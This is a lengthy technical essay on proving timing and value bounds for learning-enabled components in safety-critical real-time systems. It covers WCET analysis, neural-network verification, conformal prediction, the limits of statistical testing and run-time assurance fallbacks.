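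Engineers therefore don't have to argue that no unexpected task will appear, because the program cannot create one. The software that manages the tasks can also be smaller, which makes it easier to certify. But a Ravenscar task can still contain a loop whose running time nobody has bounded, so engineers need to find a WCET for each task.

Restrictions can also be relaxed in stages. Ada 2022 added a looser profile, Jorvik, which allows several tasks to wait on the same object.

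The 2020 model restricts only how a robot is described, and labelling each component with v, vT and c does not change the robot itself. The robot's builders could, however, make some of the model's assumptions true by writing the control program so that the stages always run in the same order and each has one implementation.

Engineers could also keep a network's running time nearly constant by fixing the number of layers and turning off optimisations that depend on the input. Abdelzaher and colleagues describe an attack that exploited such optimisations, using specially made inputs to increase a network's energy use and delay by up to 30 times. Without the optimisations, the network would be slower on ordinary inputs, but engineers could trust c more.

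A component's output value is harder to control in this way. If a learned component can adjust a conventional controller's chosen speed by at most 2 km/h, the car's target speed will stay close to that choice whatever the network computes. A pedestrian detector has no comparable safe range, because an output of "clear" is either right or wrong. Builders can therefore make the order of the stages and the running times fit the model, but they often cannot guarantee the bound on value that the safety proof depends on.

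### Whether real components fit, and whether it matters

The model may not fit any real learned component. In both 2020 papers, Agrawal and colleagues say they are still evaluating specific LECs to find out, and will generalise the model if necessary. The model's defenders can reply that even a poor fit would show which number is missing and what builders would have to change.

Later work only partly supports this reply. Researchers fitted real classifiers to models of IDK cascades, but they did not produce the guaranteed minimum value that the 2020 model depends on.

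Another worry is that researchers will study what is tractable instead of what is dangerous. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, consider a robot that parks cars. Customers and regulators might ask whether it would notice a child left in a car or a pet asleep under one, and what it would do next. Harel and colleagues argue that developers can't meet such challenges merely by adding sensors, safety components and test cases. They think many would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning. In the 2020 model, someone has already dealt with these challenges by setting the target value, V.

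The best defence of starting with a restricted model is that researchers can divide the work. A robot that notices a child too late is also dangerous, and scheduling researchers know how to make systems respond in time. Agrawal and colleagues also claim to have taken only a first step. This defence is reasonable, but most of the ECRTS paper is about speed, and its safety argument consists of a simple inequality and a set of bounds that other people have to find.

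### Proofs about models and proofs about systems

People may also mistake a proof about the model for a proof about the system. Mok (1983), in *Fundamental Design Problems of Distributed Systems for the Hard-Real-Time Environment*, pointed out that a program can implement its intended algorithm correctly and still fail because its timing is not what the designers assumed. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, similarly objects to the term "digital twin" because it suggests a match with the real world that no model can achieve.

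This problem has affected even one of scheduling theory's main successes. Most cars use Controller Area Network (CAN) to connect their electronic control units, and engineers can calculate the longest time a message might take to arrive. The calculation assumed that each unit always sends its most urgent message first, but Davis reports that many units send messages in the order in which they were queued. An urgent message may have to wait behind less urgent ones and arrive later than the calculated limit. Researchers have since extended the analysis to cover such queues.

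The proof can also be wrong. In 2007 Davis, Burns and two colleagues corrected the standard analysis for CAN in a paper subtitled "Refuted, Revisited and Revised". Engineers had used the earlier analysis for more than a decade, and it could wrongly show that messages would always meet their deadlines.

An advantage of formal models is that they state their assumptions, and engineers can check an assumption more easily once it is written down. Anyone who knows that the CAN analysis assumes a particular kind of queue can find out which kind the hardware uses. Less formal safety arguments also rest on assumptions, but these may never be written down. However, writing down a value bound doesn't tell engineers how to check it. If v is too high, they may find out only when the component yields less than v, and not even then if the monitor cannot detect the poor result.

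### Whether the step is necessary or only useful

"Necessary" is too strong if it literally means that nobody can make learned components safe without first analysing this model. Northrop Grumman's engineers had combined bounds with run-time monitoring before 2020. The work on the chain was clearly useful, since the 2022 model reuses its pairing of worst-case and typical bounds and a version of its safety check. But the 2022 model's free order, multiplied uncertainties and deadline don't depend on anyone having solved the chain first.

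Agrawal and colleagues may have meant only that researchers need to understand some simple case before complicated ones. This is more plausible, but it would justify starting with almost any simple model, and other starting points don't involve a simple model at all.

Engineers could test the complete system and use statistics to put an upper limit on its probability of failure. Suppose that it fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5 per cent when N is about 3/p. Engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that p is below one in a thousand, and about 3 billion to claim that it is below one in a billion.

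This method needs no value bounds, and it includes any effect that one stage has on another. If a vehicle checks for hazards ten times a second, a fleet of 1,000 can complete 3 billion checks in under four days. However, successive checks cover nearly the same scene, so they are far from independent. If only one check a minute counts as independent, the fleet needs almost six years of continuous driving without an error. Someone must also confirm that every answer was right, and the conditions must match those the vehicles will meet in service.

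Engineers who change a network have to start the tests again. Under the restricted model, they would only have to find new bounds for the component they changed and rebuild the tables, which is an advantage if they can find the bounds. They might also be able to combine the two approaches. Abdelzaher and colleagues, who include Baruah, recommend investigating probabilistic bounds on both response times and the quality of solutions.

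Developers could instead begin with uses in which errors do little harm, such as a slow robot that carries parts across a fenced factory floor. They would learn how the component typically performs and what makes it fail, without first having to prove a minimum level of performance. This approach restricts where people use the system, much as regulators can by approving narrow uses first. It also resembles existing practice, which Rueß describes as limited to deterministic systems in well-defined settings, usually with a human operator as the last resort. But a good record on a factory floor is weak evidence that the robot would be safe on streets, because it will not have encountered children or cyclists.

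Harel and colleagues would start from a broader foundation that includes better ways to specify what a system should do. For example, the developers of a cleaning robot could specify where it should sweep, what kinds of dirt it should remove, or how the floor should look afterwards. A robot could satisfy one of these specifications and fail another, so developers have to choose a specification before they can set a meaningful target value. If so, the analysis of the chain is not the first step either, because specification comes before it.

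Agrawal and colleagues also claim that the effort to find minimum values for learned components is "unavoidable". That is not always true, because a component with no guarantee passes their own safety check when the other stages can guarantee the whole target.

However, engineers cannot rely on such a component to reach the target. In perception, they often turned to machine learning because no conventional program was good enough. If the conventional implementations together cannot guarantee the target, the model can guarantee it in every run only if engineers can prove that at least one learned component has a minimum value above zero.

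## Obtaining guaranteed bounds on time and value

Agrawal and colleagues want tools that give guaranteed bounds on value, as existing tools do for running time. Engineers can already find a worst-case execution time (WCET) for most safety-critical software, though learned components make this harder because they usually run on shared hardware. Guaranteeing a minimum value is a different kind of problem because value also depends on the world outside the computer.

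### How engineers find a WCET

Static timing analysis examines a program's instructions without running them. The analyst first establishes which paths the program can take and how many times each loop can repeat. The analyst then works out how long each block of instructions can take on the target processor, assuming that data has to come from slow memory unless the analysis proves otherwise. The worst-case execution time (WCET) bound is the time along the slowest possible path.

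Suppose a loop repeats at most 100 times. Each pass runs either a block that takes up to 8 microseconds or one that takes up to 5, plus 2 microseconds of overhead. The bound is 100 × (8 + 2) = 1,000 microseconds. If the analyst can also prove that the slow block runs only on the first pass, the bound falls to 10 + 99 × 7 = 703 microseconds. Both bounds hold for every input, tested or not, because the analysis covers every path.

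Neural networks suit this method well. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 500 outputs performs 500,000 multiplications whether the camera image shows an empty road or a crowd. The number of layers is also fixed, so the design gives the loop limits, which are often hard to find in ordinary software.

The code around a network can be less regular than the network itself. Many object detectors finish with a conventional routine that removes overlapping boxes around the same object, and it takes longer when there are more boxes. Engineers can bound its time by limiting the number of boxes, but the detector may then drop objects in a very crowded scene.

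### Interference on shared accelerators

Most large networks run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), an accelerator that performs thousands of multiplications at once. Each run does the same amount of arithmetic, but the running time also depends on how quickly data arrives from memory and what else is using the chip.

A detector that takes 20 milliseconds when it runs alone, nearly all of it spent waiting for memory, may need 40 when a mapping program uses half of the memory bandwidth. Static analysis has trouble predicting such delays because manufacturers publish little about how their GPUs divide work between programs. Engineers often measure the running time instead and add a margin, such as 50 per cent, without knowing the true maximum. In this example, measuring the detector alone and adding that margin would give 30 milliseconds, which is less than the 40 it may need.

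TimeWall, a framework that researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill presented in 2021, addresses the problem by isolating components. It gives each component repeating time slots during which no other component can use the same processor cores or accelerator. Engineers can then find a time limit for the detector on its own and keep that limit when another team rewrites the mapping program.

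Isolation slows the system down. A GPU generally has to finish a piece of work once it has started, so the scheduler must not start anything that could run past the end of a slot. If slots last 10 milliseconds and the longest piece of work takes 2, the GPU may stand idle for up to a fifth of each slot. The detector also has to wait for its slot, and engineers must include that wait in its response time. Even so, when they can't prove a time limit for the system as it stands, they can change the schedule or the hardware so that one holds.

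### Why value is harder to bound

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give a definition of error that makes the difference clear. Let N(x) be the network's answer to an input x, let f(x) be the correct answer, and let Op(x) be the probability that x occurs in service, which engineers call the operational profile. The expected error is then

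the sum of Op(x) over all inputs x for which N(x) ≠ f(x).

Engineers know the trained network N completely. They know f only for labelled examples and have to estimate Op, but a WCET analysis doesn't require f or Op.

The operational profile can affect the error rate as much as the network does. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1 image in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. If a tenth of its images come from night driving, its overall error rate is about 0.11 per cent. For a taxi company that does half its driving at night, the same detector's error rate would be about 0.51 per cent.

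The worst-case value bound v has to hold for every input that can occur, however rarely, so it does not depend on these proportions and is much stricter. If a component's answer is either right or wrong, and a wrong answer has a value of 0, a single input that the component gets wrong makes v equal to 0. Bensalem and colleagues think failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect model of any real-world task is unlikely. If they are right, a realistic pedestrian detector has a v of 0 under this definition.

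Some errors would remain even with unlimited training. Bensalem and colleagues divide the error into three parts. One arises because training did not find the best parameters for the network, and another because the network's design limits what it can represent. No classifier can remove the third, the Bayes error, because the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, a dark shape at the roadside could be a bin or a crouching person, and if the two produce identical pixels, any answer the network gives will be wrong in one of the two cases. A different sensor might reduce this error, but proving more about the network cannot.

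A guaranteed value above zero is more plausible when value comes in degrees, as with an estimate of the distance to the car ahead. If engineers could prove that the error never exceeds 2 metres, they could give the estimate a positive v and allow for that error elsewhere in the system.

### How large the guarantee has to be

The bound does not need to be close to a component's usual performance to be useful. In the two-stage example, the target is 10, and the strongest second-stage implementation, B1, guarantees 7. The safety check therefore admits the quick first-stage implementation, A2, if

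v + 7 ≥ 10,

so v must be at least 3. A2 typically yields 6, so engineers need to guarantee only half of its typical value.

The table shows how the time limits depend on what they can prove about A2, with all the other numbers unchanged.

| Guaranteed value of A2 | Is A2 safe to run first? | Best limit in typical runs | Best limit in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | no | 40 | 50 |
| 3 to 5 | yes | 30 | 50 |
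| 6 | yes | 30 | 30 |

With a bound of 0, the system has to start with A1, so its best typical run takes 30 + 10 = 40 units of time instead of 10 + 20 = 30. Raising the bound from 3 to 5 does not help, because the system still needs B1 if the first stage yields only 5. A bound of 6 equals the typical value, so the system can always follow A2 with B2 and finish within 30 units.

Engineers can therefore work out which thresholds matter before starting a laborious proof. In this example, proving that A2 always yields at least 3 is as useful as proving the tighter bound of 5, while proving a bound of only 2 is no more useful than having no proof.

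The threshold also depends on the guarantee for B1. If B1 could guarantee only 5, A2 would need a v of 5, and the 4 in the original example would no longer be enough.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification is the most direct way to look for a v. A verification tool takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input for which the property does not hold.

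For example, a very small network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, while the second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method computes the range of each neuron's output from the range of its inputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum, which is too loose to prove the property. The upper bound is too high because the method doesn't account for the two neurons never being active at the same time. The tool can fix this by splitting the input range at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. The same limit holds when x is between −1 and 0, which completes the proof.

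Real tools use tighter estimates than simple ranges, and they split a problem into cases when the estimate is still too loose. With n neurons of this kind, there may be up to 2ⁿ cases. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that neural-network verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every problem. They add that the remaining difficulties keep verification from working on the very large networks used in many real applications.

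Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the same tool won again, against twelve others. The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters.

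The size of a network is a poor guide to how useful a proof about it is, because much depends on the set of inputs the proof covers. One set of problems comes from ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. A tool can therefore prove properties that hold across large regions of possible encounters. Such proofs originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 the competition allowed just under two minutes for each.

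For images, the sets are usually tiny. In the MetaRoom problems, a network has to keep recognising an object while the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. In another group of problems, each colour value in a small image may change by at most one step out of 255. The two networks in that group classify only about 60 per cent of unchanged test images correctly, and proving the property for every image in the problem set would not improve that accuracy.

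Engineers also could not cover all images by verifying one small set at a time. Each image in that group has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. A set that lets each value move one level up or down covers three levels per value, so covering every possible image would take more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ sets. Nearly all of those images would be noise that no camera produces, but to exclude them, engineers would have to define which images a camera can produce. To prove anything useful about the rest, they would also have to define which ones contain a pedestrian.

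A promising way around this is to have another network generate the images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator draws the view from a car, given the distance to another vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. A verification tool can treat the pair as a single network with five inputs and try to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

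This is close to what the 2020 model needs, since a limit on the distance error could serve as a value bound for perception. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which excludes heavy rain if the generator never learnt to produce it. The pictures in the benchmark are also at most 64 pixels wide, and each problem covers only a small range of distances and surroundings.

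### Verifying a controller together with the vehicle

Verification looks better suited to controllers, which often have few inputs and whose effects engineers can describe with equations of motion. Sasaki and colleagues describe a competition in which four tools analysed 12 systems where a network controls something physical, such as a car or an aircraft.

In one of them, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the speed of a car following another car. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tool has to show that for the next 5 seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, this minimum gap is 52 metres. The proof has to cover every starting state in a set, with the following car 79 to 100 metres behind and the speeds of both cars known to within 0.2 metres per second.

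A proof like this can supply a guaranteed v if engineers define the controller's value as the gap that remains, because the proof gives the minimum size of that gap. It would also account for the effect of the controller's decisions over time, which a proof about the network alone leaves out.

But the network in this example receives the exact distance and speed of the car ahead. In a real car, a perception component would have to estimate them, and the proof would hold only while the estimates were good enough. The engineers could allow for errors of up to 2 metres by proving the property for a wider range of inputs, but they would still need evidence that the errors stay within that limit. The equations that model the vehicle could also be wrong, for instance if they assume a dry road and the road is wet. So even after the controller is verified, much of the problem remains in perception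 and in the model of the vehicle.

### Whether the proofs themselves are reliable

Verification tools can make mistakes. In 2025 the competition's organisers gave 10 points for a right answer and subtracted 150 for a wrong one. Under their stricter rules for counterexamples, three of the seven tools still gave answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One of these tools had 55 such answers, but its designer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". The other two had 5 and 2.

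Some disagreements came from rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded their calculations differently. The organisers responded in 2026 by checking every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't solve the underlying problem, because many verification methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide. A network in service could therefore break a property that a tool had proved under that assumption.

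Engineers can reduce this risk by proving slightly more than they need, such as an error below 1.99 metres when the limit is 2. Bugs are harder to guard against. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University developed in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its result is impressive, but a good competition score does not prove that a tool is free of bugs. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other programs can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the tool.

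### Statistical limits and conformal prediction

Statistical methods avoid most of the difficulties with large networks because they treat the network as a black box. Engineers run it on a sample of inputs with known answers and infer how it will perform on future inputs.

Conformal prediction is a simple and popular method of this kind. Suppose engineers want a limit on the distance error that holds 99 per cent of the time. They collect 999 images not used for training, run the network on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The limit is the 990th error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the next image will have an error of at most 0.8 metres with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

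More generally, with n examples and an allowed failure probability of α, the limit is the error in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The size of the network and the shape of the error distribution don't matter. The developers of two of the tools in the 2026 competition use the method for this reason, although, according to Ladner and colleagues' report, one of the tools provides "only probabilistic guarantees".

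The 99 per cent figure is an average over all conditions. If 1 per cent of the images show fog, the network could exceed the limit in every foggy image and still satisfy the guarantee. Engineers can calculate separate limits for fog and clear weather, but only if they anticipate that fog might matter and have enough examples of each.

The assumption that future images resemble the sample is also easy to break. For example, Cofer's demonstration network learnt from morning images but then ran at four in the afternoon. A limit calculated from more morning images would not have been valid for that afternoon run. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, call this problem dataset shift and note that learned components are susceptible to it.

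Asaadi and colleagues worked on a similar task, in which a network of about 100 layers estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway. They wanted a probability distribution for the network's error to support claims about whether the aircraft would stay within a permitted distance of the line. Their method, Gaussian process regression, assumes that errors on different inputs follow a joint normal distribution and that a chosen formula describes how closely errors on any two inputs are related.

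A normal distribution of the error gives more information than a single limit, but it has no largest value, so it cannot provide a worst case. Suppose the error averages zero with a standard deviation of half a metre. It then exceeds 1.5 metres in about 0.3 per cent of cases. Errors exceed about 3 metres only once in a billion cases, so there would be hardly any data at that distance to show whether the normal distribution still fits.

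### How far testing can go

Testing the finished system in service avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it takes far too long when the permitted failure rate is very low. The rule for failure-free tests, which requires about 3/p trials for 95 per cent confidence, also applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving day and night would take 34 years. A single failure, even one due to bad luck, would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours.

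Learned components make this worse because developers retrain them often. Suppose the same fleet receives a new network every month. Each version accumulates about 7.3 million hours, enough to support a claimed failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 400 times the permitted rate. Engineers can count the hours from earlier versions only if they can argue that the new network is at least as safe as the old one.

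Conformal prediction has the same limitation. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, it requires at least 999,999,999 examples with known answers. With exactly that many, the error bound is the largest error in the sample.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot achieve provable guarantees, so engineers will have to settle for statistical ones. They propose analysing the system as a whole before examining the learned components in detail. Engineers would work out how a failure rate for the system translates into failure rates for its components, then collect statistical evidence for each component. This could make the testing more manageable, because a component may be allowed to fail more often than the system if other parts can catch its errors. But the proposal was a research programme in 2023, and it leaves open how the guarantees would combine.

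### Which methods can supply v

Testing works much better for the typical value bound, vT. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using the smallest value from a large set of typical runs, but don't say how many runs are enough. Engineers can use the rule for failure-free tests to choose that number and to quantify "extremely unlikely". If they take the smallest value from 3,000 independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 future runs under the same conditions will yield less.

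| Method | What it establishes | What engineers must assume | Bound it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of a network | A property holds for every input in a set | The set includes every input in service, and the property captures what matters | v, mainly for networks with few inputs |
| Verification of a controller and vehicle | The vehicle stays safe from every starting state in a set | The equations of motion and the sensor readings are accurate enough | v |
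| Conformal prediction | A limit on error in a chosen share of cases | Future inputs come from the same source as the sample | vT |
| Gaussian process regression | A probability distribution for errors | Errors follow the assumed distribution | vT |
| Testing | A limit on how often failures occur | The network and its conditions stay the same | vT |

The "ask" is therefore achievable for some small controllers. Engineers need machine learning most for perception, but nothing in the table can supply a v that covers ordinary driving for components that interpret camera images. Faster verification tools will help only partly, because someone must still define the inputs and the correct answers.

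The safety proof allows a statistical limit in place of v if a small risk is acceptable, but its conclusion is then weaker. A run can miss the target only if some implementation it executes falls below its stated bound. The probability of missing the target is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each implementation would fall below its bound, whether or not these failures are independent.

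In the example, a system that optimises for typical runs starts with A2 and may follow it with B1, B2 or B3. If each of the four would fall below its bound in at most 1 run in 1,000, the system misses its target in at most 4 runs in 1,000. Engineers can't halve this figure because only two implementations execute in each run. The system chooses B1 when A2 has done badly, perhaps because of fog, and fog may make B1 do badly too. B1 could have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 across all conditions and still fail in most of the runs that use it.

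For many everyday robots, 4 slow or clumsy runs in 1,000 might be acceptable. To keep the total to at most 10⁻⁹, each of the four implementations would need a failure probability of no more than 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run. By the rule for failure-free tests, showing this would take about 12 billion independent runs of each implementation without a failure.

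## Measuring value at run time and falling back to a trusted component

Even if every bound is true, an adaptive schedule is safe only if the system measures each stage's value correctly, because it uses that measurement to choose the next implementation. Agrawal and colleagues' run-time algorithms add up the values obtained as if the monitor always measured them correctly.

### What a wrong reading does

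In the two-stage example, if A2 yields 4 but the monitor reports 6, the scheduler chooses B2 and the run can finish with 8 instead of the required 10.

Both components stayed within their worst-case bounds, but the run missed its target. The system recorded 6 + 4 = 10, so an engineer who read the log afterwards would find nothing wrong.

The table shows what happens for each possible reading when A2's true value is 4.

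| Reported value | Next implementation | Guaranteed total | Total if the second stage is typical | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | B1 | 11 | at least 12 | 60 |
| 6 | B2 | 8 | at least 8 | 30 |
| 7 to 9 | B3 | 7 | at least 10 | 20 |

In most runs, a reading of 7 does less harm than a reading of 6 because B3 typically yields more than B2. This is a coincidence of the numbers used here, and the guaranteed total is still lower. The static schedule of A1 followed by B2 avoids the problem because it doesn't use a monitor.

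If engineers know that a reading exceeds the true value by at most e, they can subtract e from it and credit the stage with either the result or its guaranteed value v, whichever is larger. The credit then never exceeds the true value, so the safety proof still holds.

The correction can raise the limit for typical runs considerably. Suppose that readings can be up to 1 too high but are never too low. When A2 yields its typical 6, the monitor may report 6, and the scheduler then counts only 5. It therefore needs B1, for a total of up to 60. If the system starts with A1 instead, the scheduler counts at least 6 of the typical 7, and B2 completes the run within 50. So the best limit for typical runs rises from 30 to 50, which the static schedule already achieves without a monitor.

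When engineers can estimate only how often a reading is too high, they have to add that probability to the probability that a component falls below its bound. If the components together could cause at most 4 missed targets in 1,000 runs, a monitor that overstates A2's value once in 1,000 runs raises that maximum to 5.

### Comparing the output with an independent measurement

The most convincing reading comes from a different instrument that measures the same quantity as the network. In Cofer's taxiing demonstration at Collins Aerospace, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and so do three conventional monitors. The first adds up velocity readings from GPS, the second finds the painted line with ordinary edge detection, and the third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors.

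Inertial estimates deteriorate quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Cofer's system therefore uses the inertial monitor only when GPS and the vision monitor are unavailable, and starts it from their most recent best estimate. When they are available, the system gives priority to GPS and uses the vision monitor to correct its position.

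Pairing a network with a conventional monitor makes sense when the monitor can be cruder than the network, because if it were as good, engineers could leave the network out. For example, a network may need to steer an aircraft to within half a metre of the runway centreline, while the monitor needs to check only that the aircraft is still well inside the runway's edges. Cofer notes that engineers may not be able to define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

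Taxiing is also a favourable case because the centreline doesn't move and the aircraft carries a database of runways, whereas a car has no such record of where pedestrians are. A laser scanner might confirm that something solid is 20 metres ahead, which is enough reason to brake, but it would not show that a detector had found everyone near the road.

### Checking the answer with a conventional program

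Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Learning-assisted schedulability analysis* (Baruah, Ekberg and Sudvarg, 2025) uses this to make a neural network safe for predicting whether every task on a processor will meet its deadlines. Wrongly predicting a missed deadline wastes capacity, but failing to predict one could be dangerous.

Their first network answered only yes or no. For sets of four tasks with fixed priorities, it was right more than 95 per cent of the time, but it wrongly passed 1.8 per cent of all the sets. They then trained another network to predict each task's response time, the longest the task can take to finish after it arrives. These predictions serve as a certificate that a short conventional program can check.

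Suppose that task B runs for 3 units of time at most once every 20, and task A runs for 4 and has a deadline of 10. B has the higher priority. In a period of length R, B can run at most ⌈R/20⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up. A prediction R for task A is valid if

4 + 3 × ⌈R/20⌉ ≤ R.

A prediction of 7 passes, since 4 + 3 = 7. A prediction of 8 also passes, because it is higher than necessary but still within the deadline. A prediction of 6 fails, so the system rejects a set of tasks that would have met its deadlines. If A's deadline were 6, no prediction could satisfy both the inequality and the deadline, so the system would reject the set however inaccurate the network was.

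Because a prediction that is too short always fails the check, Baruah and colleagues trained the network to favour overestimates by multiplying the error of each underestimate by 100 before squaring it. For sets of four tasks, accuracy was 85.1 per cent before checking and 82.7 per cent afterwards. The checker rejected every set that the network had wrongly classified as able to meet its deadlines, and the system still accepted 74.1 per cent of the sets that could meet them.

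On a small industrial computer, the trained network always finished within a millisecond, while the exact conventional method sometimes took almost 70 milliseconds. The exact method's average time was less than a thousandth of its longest, so it was usually faster than the network, whose benefit here is a predictable running time.

The approach works only for problems in the class NP, where a "yes" answer can be verified quickly with a short certificate. Baruah and colleagues could not apply it to processors that always run the task with the earliest deadline. For these processors, the known test may have to compare the work due with the time available at exponentially many moments to confirm a "yes", and complexity theory suggests that no short certificate exists.

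Perception has a similar asymmetry, though this is an analogy and not a theorem. A detector that reports a pedestrian can give her position, and another sensor can check that spot. A report of "clear" lets the car keep moving, but confirming it would require checking every spot.

In the restricted model, a checker of this kind solves the measurement problem, but the network's guaranteed value v is still 0 because its answer may fail the check and be worth nothing. This matters little if refusing is safe. For example, a computer that cannot confirm that it has room for a new task can decline the task and continue its existing ones.

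### Relying on the component's own confidence

Most classifiers output a confidence score with each answer, so using it as the measurement requires no extra sensor or checker. Baruah and colleagues treat each component in their 2022 model of hazard checks as a black box that outputs its own uncertainty.

An error in the uncertainty that a component reports has the same effect as a faulty monitor. In the paper's three-component example, C3 might report an uncertainty of 10⁻⁶ when the true figure is 10⁻⁵, its worst-case bound. The system then runs C1, which guarantees 10⁻³, and accepts the path as clear because the two figures multiply to 10⁻⁹, the permitted level. The true product is 10⁻⁸, which is ten times too high.

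Such scores are useful only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, 95 per cent of the answers given with 95 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration therefore depends on the collection of inputs as well as the network, and it can be lost when the inputs change.

The usual calculation shows why. A classifier computes a score for each class, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. If "clear" scores 8 and "obstacle" scores 2, the confidence in "clear" is

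e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + e²) ≈ 99.8 per cent.

Only the difference between the scores matters. An image unlike anything in the training data can also produce scores of 8 and 2, because the calculation doesn't measure how unfamiliar the image is.

Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, which they choose by comparing confidence with accuracy on labelled images. For example, dividing scores of 8 and 2 by 2 gives 4 and 1, which lowers the confidence to about 95 per cent. But no constant can give the correct confidence for both clear-weather and foggy images if the network produces the same scores for both and is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 70 per cent in fog.

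The 2025 scheduling experiments show how much reliability can change with the inputs. When Baruah and colleagues generated new sets of four tasks in a different way, accuracy after checking fell from 82.7 to 66.1 per cent. They measured accuracy, not calibration, but an engineer who attached the first figure to every answer would have overstated the network's reliability on the new sets by almost 17 percentage points. The conventional checker still excluded every wrong "yes", because its test doesn't depend on how the tasks were generated.

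Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. This can reveal some unfamiliar inputs, but networks with similar designs and training data may give the same wrong answer. Very small uncertainties are also hard to confirm. To test whether answers with a stated uncertainty of 10⁻⁶ are that reliable, engineers would need about 3 million independent, labelled examples of such answers without an error.

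Confidence has a smaller role in Cofer's system. One monitor estimates whether the current image resembles the network's training data. The system uses this estimate to decide whether the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after a temporary intervention, while the conventional monitors check the aircraft's position.

### How run-time assurance works

Instead of measuring how good each output is, engineers can check whether the system is still in a state from which it can reach safety. This approach is called run-time assurance. In 2019 de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems*, summarised its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It works as follows:

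1. A complex component, which may be an LEC, proposes what the system should do. Engineers can optimise it for performance and don't have to verify it.
2. A monitor measures the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
3. A switching rule compares that state with a boundary that engineers have calculated in advance.
4. If the state crosses the boundary, a simple, verified fallback takes control.

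The boundary has to lie well inside the limit of safety. Suppose a robot is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second and its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres, so a designer might switch to the fallback when the wall is 10 metres away.

That would be too late, because the learned controller may stay in control for another 0.3 seconds if the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act. If the robot accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, it travels 3.1 metres, reaches 10.6 metres per second, and then needs 11.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the wall is less than 14.3 metres away, or 14.8 metres if the distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre.

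de Niz and colleagues define the general rule precisely. They start with the set of safe states, which in this case are those in which the robot has not hit the wall. Within it they find the largest set of "enforceable" states, where at least one action always leads to another enforceable state, whatever else happens. Their monitor allows the untrusted component's action if the system is certain to stay in this set, and otherwise substitutes an action that keeps it there.

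The safety check in the restricted model follows the same logic, with the strongest later implementations acting as the fallback.

### A taxiing aircraft with a deliberately poor network

Cofer demonstrated run-time assurance on the network that guides an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The system had to keep the aircraft on the pavement and avoid unnecessary stops, because an aircraft stopped on a runway is also a hazard.

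At each moment, the system selects the conventional monitor with the highest confidence in its estimate. A contingency manager then uses that estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. With constant braking, halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter. Slowing down also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's confidence to rise, so the aircraft may not have to stop.

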